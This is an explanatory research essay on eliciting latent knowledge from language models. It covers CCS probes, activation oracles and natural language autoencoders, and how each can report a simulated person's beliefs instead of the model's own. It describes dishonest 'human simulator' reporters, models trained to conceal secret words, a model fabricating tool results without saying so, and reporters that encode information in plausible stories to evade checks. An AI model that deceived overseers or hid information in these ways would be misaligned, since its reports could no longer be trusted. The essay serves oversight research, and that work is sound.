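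The second experiment used an opinion in place of a random word. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion, assigned at random, on whether the review was positive. CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern, but less clearly unless the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than representing the opinion itself.

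The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice doesn't state an opinion on the question being tested. The model had to identify the topic of a text. In the examples it saw first, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but answered correctly on other topics. PCA and another clustering method mostly gave the right answer even for companies.

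Changing the prompt's instructions could also change the result, even without an added distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CCS and especially the clustering methods did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects what a model knows. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the relevant information was present in the activations.

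### Why a simulated person passes the test

A consistency check can't detect that a probe is reporting a simulated person's beliefs if those beliefs are consistent. In the hidden theft, the SmartVault's owner puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 1 in 9,000 and the chance that it is safe at 8,999 in 9,000. These add up to 1, so a probe reporting the owner's beliefs has a consistency loss of zero. Its confidence loss is about 0.00000001, so it scores almost perfectly even though it is wrong about the diamond.

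Further rules, such as that "A and B" can't be more probable than A, would catch people who reason badly, but not a careful person who is mistaken. The penalty in the ELK report has an advantage here, because it compares answers across many cases with what the predictor expects to see. The owner's beliefs about X are coherent, but they don't match how often the diamond looks safe. CCS checks only whether the answers to a single question agree with each other.

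Collin Burns foresaw a version of this problem. He thought existing models might represent only something like what a person would say is true, and that a much more capable model trained on human text might represent both this and its own view. CCS could find either. But he expected a model to have only a few such truth-like features, because for a random question it may be useful for the model to compute whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but probably not whether Bill Gates in particular would.

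Researchers could then look for all the truth-like features, for example by finding one and searching for another that is uncorrelated with it. Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, and choosing between 1,024 takes ten. Burns guessed that researchers would need one to three bits to pick out the right feature. He suggested getting this information from questions that only the model can answer. On these questions, a feature for human belief should give probabilities close to 50%, while a feature for the model's own view should give probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

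This test wouldn't work directly on hidden thefts, where people are confident and wrong. It could work indirectly if researchers identified the right feature on questions that people know they can't answer, then used the same feature in the vault. That requires the model to represent the truth the same way in both settings. It may not, since Jayabahu's probes for a stated bit failed when the model had to infer the bit.

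Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few candidates. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many famous individuals. Some of these characters would also be confident about questions that most people can't answer, so Burns's test wouldn't exclude them. The researchers expect that methods based on stricter consistency properties would avoid distractions like "Banana" but still fail to distinguish a character's beliefs from the model's. When polled, they were more than 95 percent confident that CCS wouldn't be directly useful for alignment, and about 70 percent confident that the wider family of methods wouldn't be either.

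Christiano thought the choice between labels and consistency mattered less than how simply a model represents the truth. If a single direction is enough to represent it, an honest reporter is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and training on labels with a complexity penalty would probably find the honest reporter too. He and Burns both thought truth would more likely than not remain easy to read for some time.

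Burns's main argument for doing without labels is that success on easy questions is then better evidence of success on hard ones. A method trained on human labels may work only where people can supply them, but a method that never uses them has no built-in reason to fail once questions become too hard for people. This advantage is limited, because the language model being probed has still learned from human writing.

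### Variants and successors

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked on a more robust version of CCS in 2023. It began by showing that the PCA method isn't as indifferent to consistency as it seems. If A is the score of a statement and B the score of its negation, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

PCA finds the direction that maximises the left side, so it favours directions along which A and B vary a lot and one is high when the other is low. The second property is roughly what negation consistency requires. This weakens one of Farquhar and colleagues' arguments. They found that CCS and PCA make similar predictions and, assuming that PCA ignores consistency, inferred that consistency has little effect on CCS's predictions. The predictions may instead be similar because contrast pairs build some consistency into both methods.

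EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, combines four goals with adjustable weights: high variance, negation consistency, similar scores for paraphrases of the same statement, and agreement with any available labels. EleutherAI trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, using the "Bob" models of Mallen and colleagues. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648. A simple supervised probe, based only on the difference between the average true and average false statement, reached 0.63, and the PCA method reached 0.611. Paraphrases helped slightly at most. Negation consistency lowered performance, and none of the best settings used it. EleutherAI called the project's experiments largely unsuccessful.

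*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distractions. It points out that normalization removes the most prominent difference between the halves of a contrast pair, but that the next most prominent one needn't be knowledge. It proposes grouping the prompts into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. In the banana experiment, for instance, subtracting separate averages for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts would remove the misleading combination and leave the sentiment of the review. But sorting prompts by their most prominent feature could remove the truth instead, if truth is the feature that separates them most clearly.

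The most successful descendant of CCS is the algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns. Instead of using a probe, it searches for a set of labels that fit together and then trains the model on them. The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples and adds others one at a time, favouring labels that the model can readily predict from the rest. It repairs logical contradictions as they appear, for example by trying every consistent pair of labels for two conflicting examples and keeping the best. The search is approximate because trying every possible labelling of a thousand examples would take far too long.

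Training on the resulting labels worked about as well as training on human labels for identifying common misconceptions, checking solutions to school mathematics problems and judging how helpful a response is. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it did better than a similar assistant trained with human supervision. These results show that a model's judgments of which answers fit together can replace human labels on ordinary tasks, but not that the method would select the truth over an equally coherent, widely held mistake.

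In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and newer methods under less favourable conditions. They used texts that could be classified in two ways, such as political statements that were true or false and also leaned left or right. The prompt specified truth, but most methods found the political leaning. With online comments, most found toxicity instead of the specified property. The experiment with distracting features in mathematics problems, described earlier, comes from the same paper.

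A second difficulty is that real data may contain few or no examples of the behaviour researchers want to detect. This is a particular problem for CCS, which subtracts averages to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". If every solution in the training data is correct, "Yes" is always true and "No" is always false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between truth and falsehood. In tests on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, and often did worse with unbalanced data.

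The third test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, on which a good method should be uncertain. The methods were often at least as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. One method, which repeatedly put the model's own earlier predictions into the prompt as examples, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes and adding correctly labelled easy examples to the CCS loss. Each helped in some cases, but no method did well on all three challenges. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has labels to check them. Two papers from late 2025 develop CCS further. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* reformulates the method, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* adds measures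 of robustness.

### Comparing the reasons for consistency

When Christiano and colleagues wrote the ELK report, they were most excited about a different use of consistency, though they admitted the idea was vague. If an honest reporter and a human simulator both give consistent answers, the answers may be consistent for different reasons.

People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. A predictor that forecasts well needs some internal structure that represents the diamond as staying in place. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose this structure, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent.

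Christiano and colleagues use "reason" to mean roughly a way of verifying that the answers will be consistent. The least informative way is to run the whole system on many cases and check. A better reason might be short. For example, if one neuron represents the diamond's presence at minute 10 and another represents its presence at minute 11, a large weight between them would explain most of the relationship. Training could then search for both a reporter and a reason for its consistency, and judge them together.

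They suggest preferring simple explanations for why a reporter's answers are consistent. The simulator's consistency takes longer to explain, because the explanation has to go from the facts about the vault to the footage, and then from the footage to the simulator's answers. They also suggest preferring explanations that depend on the predictor rather than the reporter, but they didn't know how to define that dependence.

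The third treats the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same world and that the reporter matches their concepts correctly. Evaluators would compare the probability of finding a particular reason if H is true with the probability of finding it for a random reporter. If H had a prior probability of one in a million, the reason would have to be more than about a million times more likely under H to make H probable. A human simulator's consistency would provide little evidence for H, because the simulator searches for consistent stories and would give consistent answers whether or not H was true.

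A dishonest reporter could find it hard to get around a check on why its answers are consistent. Any strategy for appearing consistent would be part of the reason, and would involve the reporter's model of the checks instead of facts about the predictor. But evaluators would need a precise definition of a reason and a practical way to find one in a large network. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center was still looking for an automatic way to explain whole networks.

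## Reporters that are themselves language models

The probes in the earlier experiments output a score for one property chosen in advance, while the reporter in the ELK report is supposed to answer any question in words. Since 2024, researchers have built reporters of roughly this kind by training one language model to answer questions about another model's activations.

Using a language model as the reporter raises both worries again. A language model has billions of parameters and contains a great deal of knowledge, so it may produce the answer by itself, as Hewitt and Liang feared a large probe would. It has also learned from human writing what people tend to say, so it already has most of what a human simulator needs.

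### Questions and answers about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) starts with two copies of a language model. One copy, the target, processes a prompt as usual. The other, the decoder, receives the target's activations and a question such as "What is the model's goal?", and has to write the answer.

Training the decoder requires activations for which someone knows the answers. Pan and colleagues get them by putting an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary user message. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the instructions, conversations that follow them, and questions and answers about how the model would behave, for 16,732 examples in all. The researchers record the target's activations at layer 15 and insert them at the bottom of the decoder, as if they were words. They then adjust the decoder to make the written answer more probable:

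loss = −log P(answer | activations, question)

The decoder could take a shortcut by recovering the instruction's words from the activations at those words. Therefore, in part of the data, the researchers supply only the activations for the user message. These still carry some information about the instruction, because the target draws on earlier words when it processes later ones.

The answers describe the instruction, and nobody measured the target's internal state. If the target ignored the instruction, the label would still be "pirate". In training, a reader's conclusion from the conversation nearly always matches what the target is disposed to do, which is another case of aliasing.

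In one test, the decoder has to identify the persona that a hidden instruction gave the target, such as Claude Shannon. The decoder receives only the activations for the user's messages. When all the candidates were scientists, it did 18.7 percentage points better than GPT-4, which was given the whole visible conversation. In another test, the target reads a phrase about a country such as Italy, and the decoder has to name the currency. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens. Across six questions of this kind, the decoder averaged 70 percent, compared with 38 percent for linear probes and 32 percent for Patchscopes, which inserts activations into an untrained copy of the model.

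The conference version, *LatentQA* (2026), calls the decoder a "more expressive probe" and suggests that it beats linear probes because a language model is more capable. But a more capable model also knows more, so it may supply part of the answer itself. When asked about a country's currency, for example, the decoder can answer "euro" after recovering only the word "Italy" from the activations.

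### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied tasks, hoping that they would then handle questions very unlike those in training. An oracle's prompt contains placeholders followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations, v, to the vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

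The added vector always has the same length as the one already there, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

The oracle trains on Pan and colleagues' questions, on yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" from seven classification datasets, and on predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on about a million examples took only 10 GPU-hours.

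Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent. In a third kind of test, an auditing agent used the oracle to identify what fine-tuning had changed in a model, and did about as well as it did with an existing method that needs tuning for each task. Across four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every interpretability baseline, and on three of them they also matched or beat the best method that only prompts the model. The researchers warn that the oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when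 they are unsure.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the oracles' vagueness to Pan and colleagues' data, because the activations may not contain the answers to its questions. To make replacement data, they have Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The label now depends on what the target went on to write, not on an instruction it might have ignored. This change raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and the full set of changes raised it to 0.435. Even after further training on narrow tasks, no oracle beat simple linear probes at those tasks.

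### Whose knowledge the answer contains

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether such answers contain anything that an observer couldn't get from the target's input or by prompting the target. They first put the questions about currencies and sports to an ordinary language model that received the text but no activations. With Llama, this text-only baseline and the LatentQA decoder both averaged 64 percent. With Ministral, the baseline averaged 68 percent and the decoder 61.

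They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. The Llama averaged 64 percent, the same as the decoder. We would therefore expect the decoder's score if it recovered the text and supplied the rest from its own knowledge.

This resembles the probe that recovers a word's identity and has memorized the word's tag, except that the decoder learned that Italy uses the euro before it saw any activations, whereas the probe memorized its tags while training on the labels. A control task might fail to detect this. The decoder's earlier training didn't include the random labels, so it might do badly on them and appear highly selective while still supplying the real answers itself.

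Li and colleagues instead varied which facts each model was trained on. They trained the target on biographies of invented people, then asked the decoder for each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and game. The averages below are for the LatentQA decoder with Llama.

| What the target had learned | What the decoder had learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people whose attributes fit their names | Nothing about them | 33% |
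| The same people with their attributes shuffled | Nothing about them | 3.5% |
| Invented people with invented attributes | Nothing about them | 0% |
| A larger set of the same kind | The same facts | 24% |
| Nothing about these people | The invented facts | 27% |

The fall from 33 to 3.5 percent suggests that the decoder had been guessing from the names. When Li and colleagues gave it activations from the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. A human simulator would behave much the same way, because a person who saw only the name would also guess the country it suggests.

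In the last row, the target lacks the relevant knowledge, yet the decoder does as well as when the target has it. Li and colleagues say a faithful decoder would have scored zero, which is slightly too strict because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would give about 10 percent. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that the target's knowledge contributed to the decoder's score. The activations may also have contained little readable information about the attributes, since even a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged only 25 percent.

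### Replies and further tests

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may hallucinate, but argue that a hallucinating decoder couldn't have done so well on the reading tasks. Li and colleagues' text-only baseline greatly weakens this argument for currencies and sports. The argument is stronger for the persona test, because the visible conversation often doesn't identify the persona. But the target's hidden instruction contained the persona's name, so the decoder may have recovered part of the target's input rather than a conclusion the target had drawn.

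Karvonen and colleagues replied with tests on secrets that appear nowhere in the input. They also rebuilt the shuffled test with their own invented people. With more training data, the oracles for open-weight models improved from about 5 percent to 14 percent, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. They point out that nobody knows what score is achievable. The targets answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly but fell to near chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not firmly represent the facts. The oracles seem to read some of what the targets learned, but they miss most of it.

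Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on ordinary models. About 600,000 of the oracles' million training examples involve words near the activations, so they suspected that many correct answers just restate nearby text. To check, they edited a model's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to reconsider, but left unchanged the words whose activations the oracle read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

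Another of their tests holds the words fixed and changes what the model knows. For example, a swimming-pool problem either gives the pool's length and width or leaves them out. The researchers took neutral fragments such as "No, because it's a" from reasoning about the complete problem and inserted them into reasoning about the incomplete one. When asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs. This seems to count against the oracle, but the researchers didn't train a probe to confirm that the activations at those fragments differed in a readable way.

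They had hoped to use the oracle on Qwen models, which withhold facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors. They also ran it without activations. It detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and seven of nine without them. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen, so it contains the same facts, and its training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them.

Bauer and colleagues answer that some of the poor results come from how people use and score the oracles. Qwen-based oracles tend to say "No" whatever the question. On a task about detecting sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83 when the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROCs, of 0.55 to 0.60, so this bias explains their result only if they calculated those AUROCs from the oracle's final answers. Supplying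 more activations also helps. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle's average rating rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with fifty, which beat a model that had read the full text.

They also suggest asking the reporter ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight samples agree. On secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but kept about a fifth of the cases. Agreement filters out wild guesses, but it wouldn't filter out a reporter that always gave the answer a person would give, because those samples would also agree.

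*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that oracles did worse when trained on the model under investigation. On one group of models with secret words, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secrets did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 percent. Linear probes could still recover the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it affected every activation in training and so never helped to distinguish one answer from another.

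### Descriptions trained without answers

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with both questions and answer labels. One model receives a single activation h and writes a description of it. A second model reads only the description and produces a guess, ĥ, at the original activation. Both train to reduce

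loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Nobody has to know what the activation means. The researchers argue that an unprompted description is also better evidence than an answer, because the model can use a question to construct a plausible guess. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead uses one model to turn the activation into text without seeing the question, and another to answer from that text. The second model can still add its own knowledge to the answer.

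A similar proposal in the ELK contest failed because a reporter could encode the information in its choice among plausible stories. The loss doesn't rule out such encoding, because it doesn't require a description to be readable or true. The descriptions start out readable because both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to the activation. In early experiments without that step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

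Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information lies in the exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps the story, and in the contest's counterexample the code is in the story itself. Another of their results suggests a mild form of this. The descriptions contain many false claims about the text, such as naming a particular historical source that the text doesn't mention. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on a related subject harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. False claims can therefore help the second model, whose training doesn't depend on whether they are true. The problem also appears outside *Natural Language Autoencoders*. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)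 cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides a stronger test of whether the descriptions add anything. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations on that text. It did better from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 phrasings tested. The same model answers in both conditions, so its general knowledge can't explain the difference. Its activations apparently contained clues from the text that it couldn't report when asked directly.

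Reports can still become less accurate while the training objective improves. Performance on the period of books improved early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing added a brief final stage in which an AI judge rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but the judge can only assess claims it can check against the text, which brings back the ELK problem of training only on what the evaluator can verify.

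### Controls that would expose a human simulator

Most of these controls test whether a reporter reads the activations at all, and a human simulator passes them because it does read the activations. Suppose the SmartVault's reporter is a human simulator. If researchers remove the activations, the reporter loses the predicted footage and its answers get worse, just as an honest reporter's would. If they substitute activations from a different plan, the simulated owner sees different footage and gives a different answer.

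The useful comparison keeps the visible evidence fixed and changes what the target model has worked out. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases. Jakkli and colleagues' swimming-pool test nearly does this, except that a person with the whole prompt could see that information was missing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a cleaner example. It used identical text with three fine-tuned versions of one model, each with its own secret word, and the descriptions named a different word for each version. They named another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent of positions.

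| Control | What it can rule out | Would it expose a human simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter receives no activations | Answers that come entirely from the reporter's own knowledge | No |
| Another model answers from the text alone | Benchmarks that don't require activations | Only if the truth differs from what the text suggests |
| Activations from a different input | A fixed answer to each question | No |
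| Same text, different internal state | Recovery of the visible text | Yes, if the correct answers differ |
| Facts that only the target knows and people have no view on | The reporter's own knowledge | Not reliably |
| Facts that only the target knows and that contradict what people would guess | The reporter's own knowledge and human guesses | Yes |

Secret words belong in the fifth row as well as the fourth. A person who sees only the text doesn't know the word, so there is no human answer for the reporter to repeat. A reporter that reads the word from the activations might still repeat the human answer when there is one, as in a hidden theft. The shuffled biographies are closer to that case because a name suggests a specific wrong answer, and the LatentQA decoder mostly failed on them.

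Success with planted secrets may also depend on how strongly fine-tuning changes the model's activations. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle could detect a slight artificial push towards pirate-like behaviour before the model's text changed. They suggest that fine-tuning a secret into a model may leave a similar signal. A fact that the model worked out for itself in one conversation could leave a much fainter one.

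Bazzani and Mossing ran a test that more closely resembles the SmartVault. They gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations at the invented passage included phrases such as "mock license records". These pointed to a fabrication, whereas someone who read only the final report could easily have believed it. The results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare methods. The transcript also showed that the tool had failed, so a reporter that simulated a careful reader could have raised the same suspicion.

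## Whether a successful readout shows what the model knows

If a reporter correctly answers questions about the diamond's location, its accuracy directly supports only the claim that the location is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations of the SmartVault's predictor. This accuracy is not direct evidence that the predictor uses the location, which would require that its forecasts be worse without it. Whether the predictor knows or believes anything is a further question, and researchers disagree about what would settle it.

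### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that probes could read the main verb's tense from the sentence vectors of such networks. Many took results like this as a sign of what a network relies on.

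Ravichander and colleagues made tense useless for the task by keeping only the roughly 70,000 of about 393,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense didn't vary across these pairs, it couldn't help a network tell one answer from another. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects. The table shows probe accuracy for one of their four architectures, where guessing would give 50 percent.

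| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Memorization can't explain this, because the words that carried the property in the probe's test data never appeared in its training data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same architecture started with random word vectors and trained on the full data, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. But even with random vectors, the probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property had been useful in training the network.

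The researchers also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, so it had no bearing on the answer. Probes still identified which strings contained a "c" with accuracy far above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

The reporter might be able to read a record of the diamond's location that the predictor doesn't use. The SmartVault's owner might not mind this in itself, but an unused record could be wrong without affecting the forecasts, so nothing in the predictor's training would have kept it accurate for unusual plans.

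### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

A direct way to test for use is to remove the information and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, asking which grammatical properties it uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property and then projected BERT's vectors so that the probe could no longer tell them apart. If W is the probe's weight matrix and h a vector, the projection P is chosen so that

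W P h = 0

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed the directions it found, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

Any damage to the vectors might harm predictions, so one control removed the same number of random directions. Another control gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If this restores performance, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop in performance. The table gives results for BERT's final layer on ordinary text, where BERT got about 94 percent of the words right before any directions were removed.

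| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions | After restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
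| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was only 0.085.

There is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, because removing information about them did far more harm than removing random directions. The errors were also of the expected kind. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess a hidden word, its accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" in place of "and".

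Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important too, but their evidence for this is weaker. They had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. When words were hidden, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either removal.

A property that has no effect at the final layer may still have been useful earlier. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries from some of its middle layers lowered its accuracy. The layers around the third were among the most important for parts of speech, but probes could read the tags accurately only towards the end of the network, so a researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have missed those earlier layers. The method also leaves in place any information that a linear probe can't find, and it removes anything that happens to correlate with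 what the probe does find. Later layers sometimes made a removed property readable again.

Even a perfect test of whether the predictor uses a record wouldn't distinguish its record of the truth from other records it uses. Removing its record of where the diamond is should harm its forecasts of any footage that shows the pedestal, and removing its record of what a guard believes should harm its forecasts of whether he raises the alarm. Both records can be decoded and both are used, so a reporter that reads the guard's belief would pass the test and still be wrong about a theft hidden from the guard.

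### When the ELK report grants that a model knows

A counterexample in the ELK report has to show that a model gave a wrong answer, A, to a question about some fact Z while knowing that A′ was a better answer. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing, but in an appendix they list features that together would strongly suggest it.

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, and A and A′ are very different.
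- Z has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge Z.
- The model's best output depends on Z.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation causes the model to achieve a lower loss.
- In the case at hand, that feature gives the model a lower loss than it would have had if A had been the better answer.

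The features aren't necessary for knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues don't know how to test for them in general. The last two features matter most because they connect the fact to the model's success at its own task.

Amnesic probing comes close to testing whether a feature contributes to the model's success. But a feature can be useful for reasons unrelated to the fact it correlates with. Elazar and colleagues' control with restored labels partly addresses this by checking whether the property itself can account for the drop in performance when the feature is removed.

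The condition about the case at hand is harder to test. Amnesic probing averages over thousands of words, and an average would barely change if a feature failed in one hidden theft. A feature that tracks how the room looks to a person is strongly correlated with where the diamond is, and it helps to forecast footage. It could therefore pass a test based on averages and still be wrong about a hidden theft, which is the case that matters to the owner.

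Suppose the thief's screen tears at minute 50, as in the earlier example, and the predictor correctly forecasts an empty pedestal. The forecast would have been wrong if the diamond had still been there, so its accuracy is good evidence that the predictor had worked out where the diamond was. If the screen never tore, the footage might be the same whether or not the diamond was behind the screen. The predictor would still have to account for the screen, but forecasting the footage correctly would no longer show that it knew about the theft, even if a probe gave the right answer.

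### Working only on clear cases

Christiano and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a formal definition of the problem before solving it. Until then, people have to judge whether a model really knew something, which they admit is unsatisfying. They defend relying on judgment because existing approaches fail even in cases where the model clearly knew, and if researchers find an approach whose only failures are debatable, they will have made a lot of progress.

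Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions with clear answers, which they call "narrow" elicitation. Suppose people explain the flu by "miasma", or bad air, while an AI explains it by viruses. Under this restriction, a wrong answer about miasma wouldn't be a counterexample, because the concept is too vague for the right answer to be clear.

Other borderline cases contain a clear question. If someone replaces a chair bit by bit between 7:05 and 7:06, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it would plainly be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues mainly want a reporter to give the reason that things look normal, so that they can distinguish cases where people look healthy on camera because they are healthy from cases where someone has worked to produce that appearance.

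Christiano and colleagues also think narrow elicitation might be enough for safety. Once it is debatable whether people are still alive and well, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to resolve the debate. But they acknowledge a serious gap. Someone might watch an advertisement that a brilliant persuader has chosen to change their values over several years. A narrow reporter has no human concept for how this works, so it may treat it as chance. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such cases separately, by comparing the person's later conclusions with those they would have reached after other, equally acceptable advertisements. This requires the AI to say what would have happened otherwise, and they don't know whether it could.

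### Whether there is a real answer to report

A commenter on one of Christiano's 2021 posts thought the distinction between honest answers and predicted human answers was unclear. The commenter argued that people choose the questions and decide which answers are useful, so any "real" answer is a human answer. For example, if someone asked a model about a security breach, "No one entered the data center" might be a reasonable reply even if an authorized employee had gone in, because the question was really about intruders.

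Christiano agreed that nobody has a precise general definition of honesty. But everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so predicting what they would say is clearly different from answering honestly. In his version of the example, an intruder enters the data center, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs and erases all evidence of the visit. A model that has inferred this and still answers "no one entered" is wrong on any reasonable reading of the question.

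I think this reply succeeds for the hard cases ELK is about. The meaning of "no one" depends on human purposes, but once those are fixed, whether an intruder entered doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The objection is stronger when the predictor's concepts don't match human ones. Researchers would then have to decide what counts as a correct translation, and Christiano and colleagues have no general account of that.

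### Whether a language model contains only simulated people

Another objection is specific to language models. In a discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a commenter argued that a base model, which has only learned to continue human text, only simulates the people who write. On this view, a search inside the model can find only simulated people, so the model has no knowledge of its own to report. The nearest thing would be something like the average opinion of all people, which the commenter would look for about halfway through the layers, before the model adjusts it for a particular speaker. Further training might turn the model into a more consistent character, but it could still produce many others, so it is unclear whose knowledge a reporter should report.

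The best reply used a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want the ones in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has eaten them. To predict what happens when the children reach the kitchen, a model has to track both what happened to the cookies and where the children think they are. The person who replied argued that it is simpler to represent one reality, and treat beliefs, lies and fiction as small departures from it, than to learn a separate reality for every speaker.

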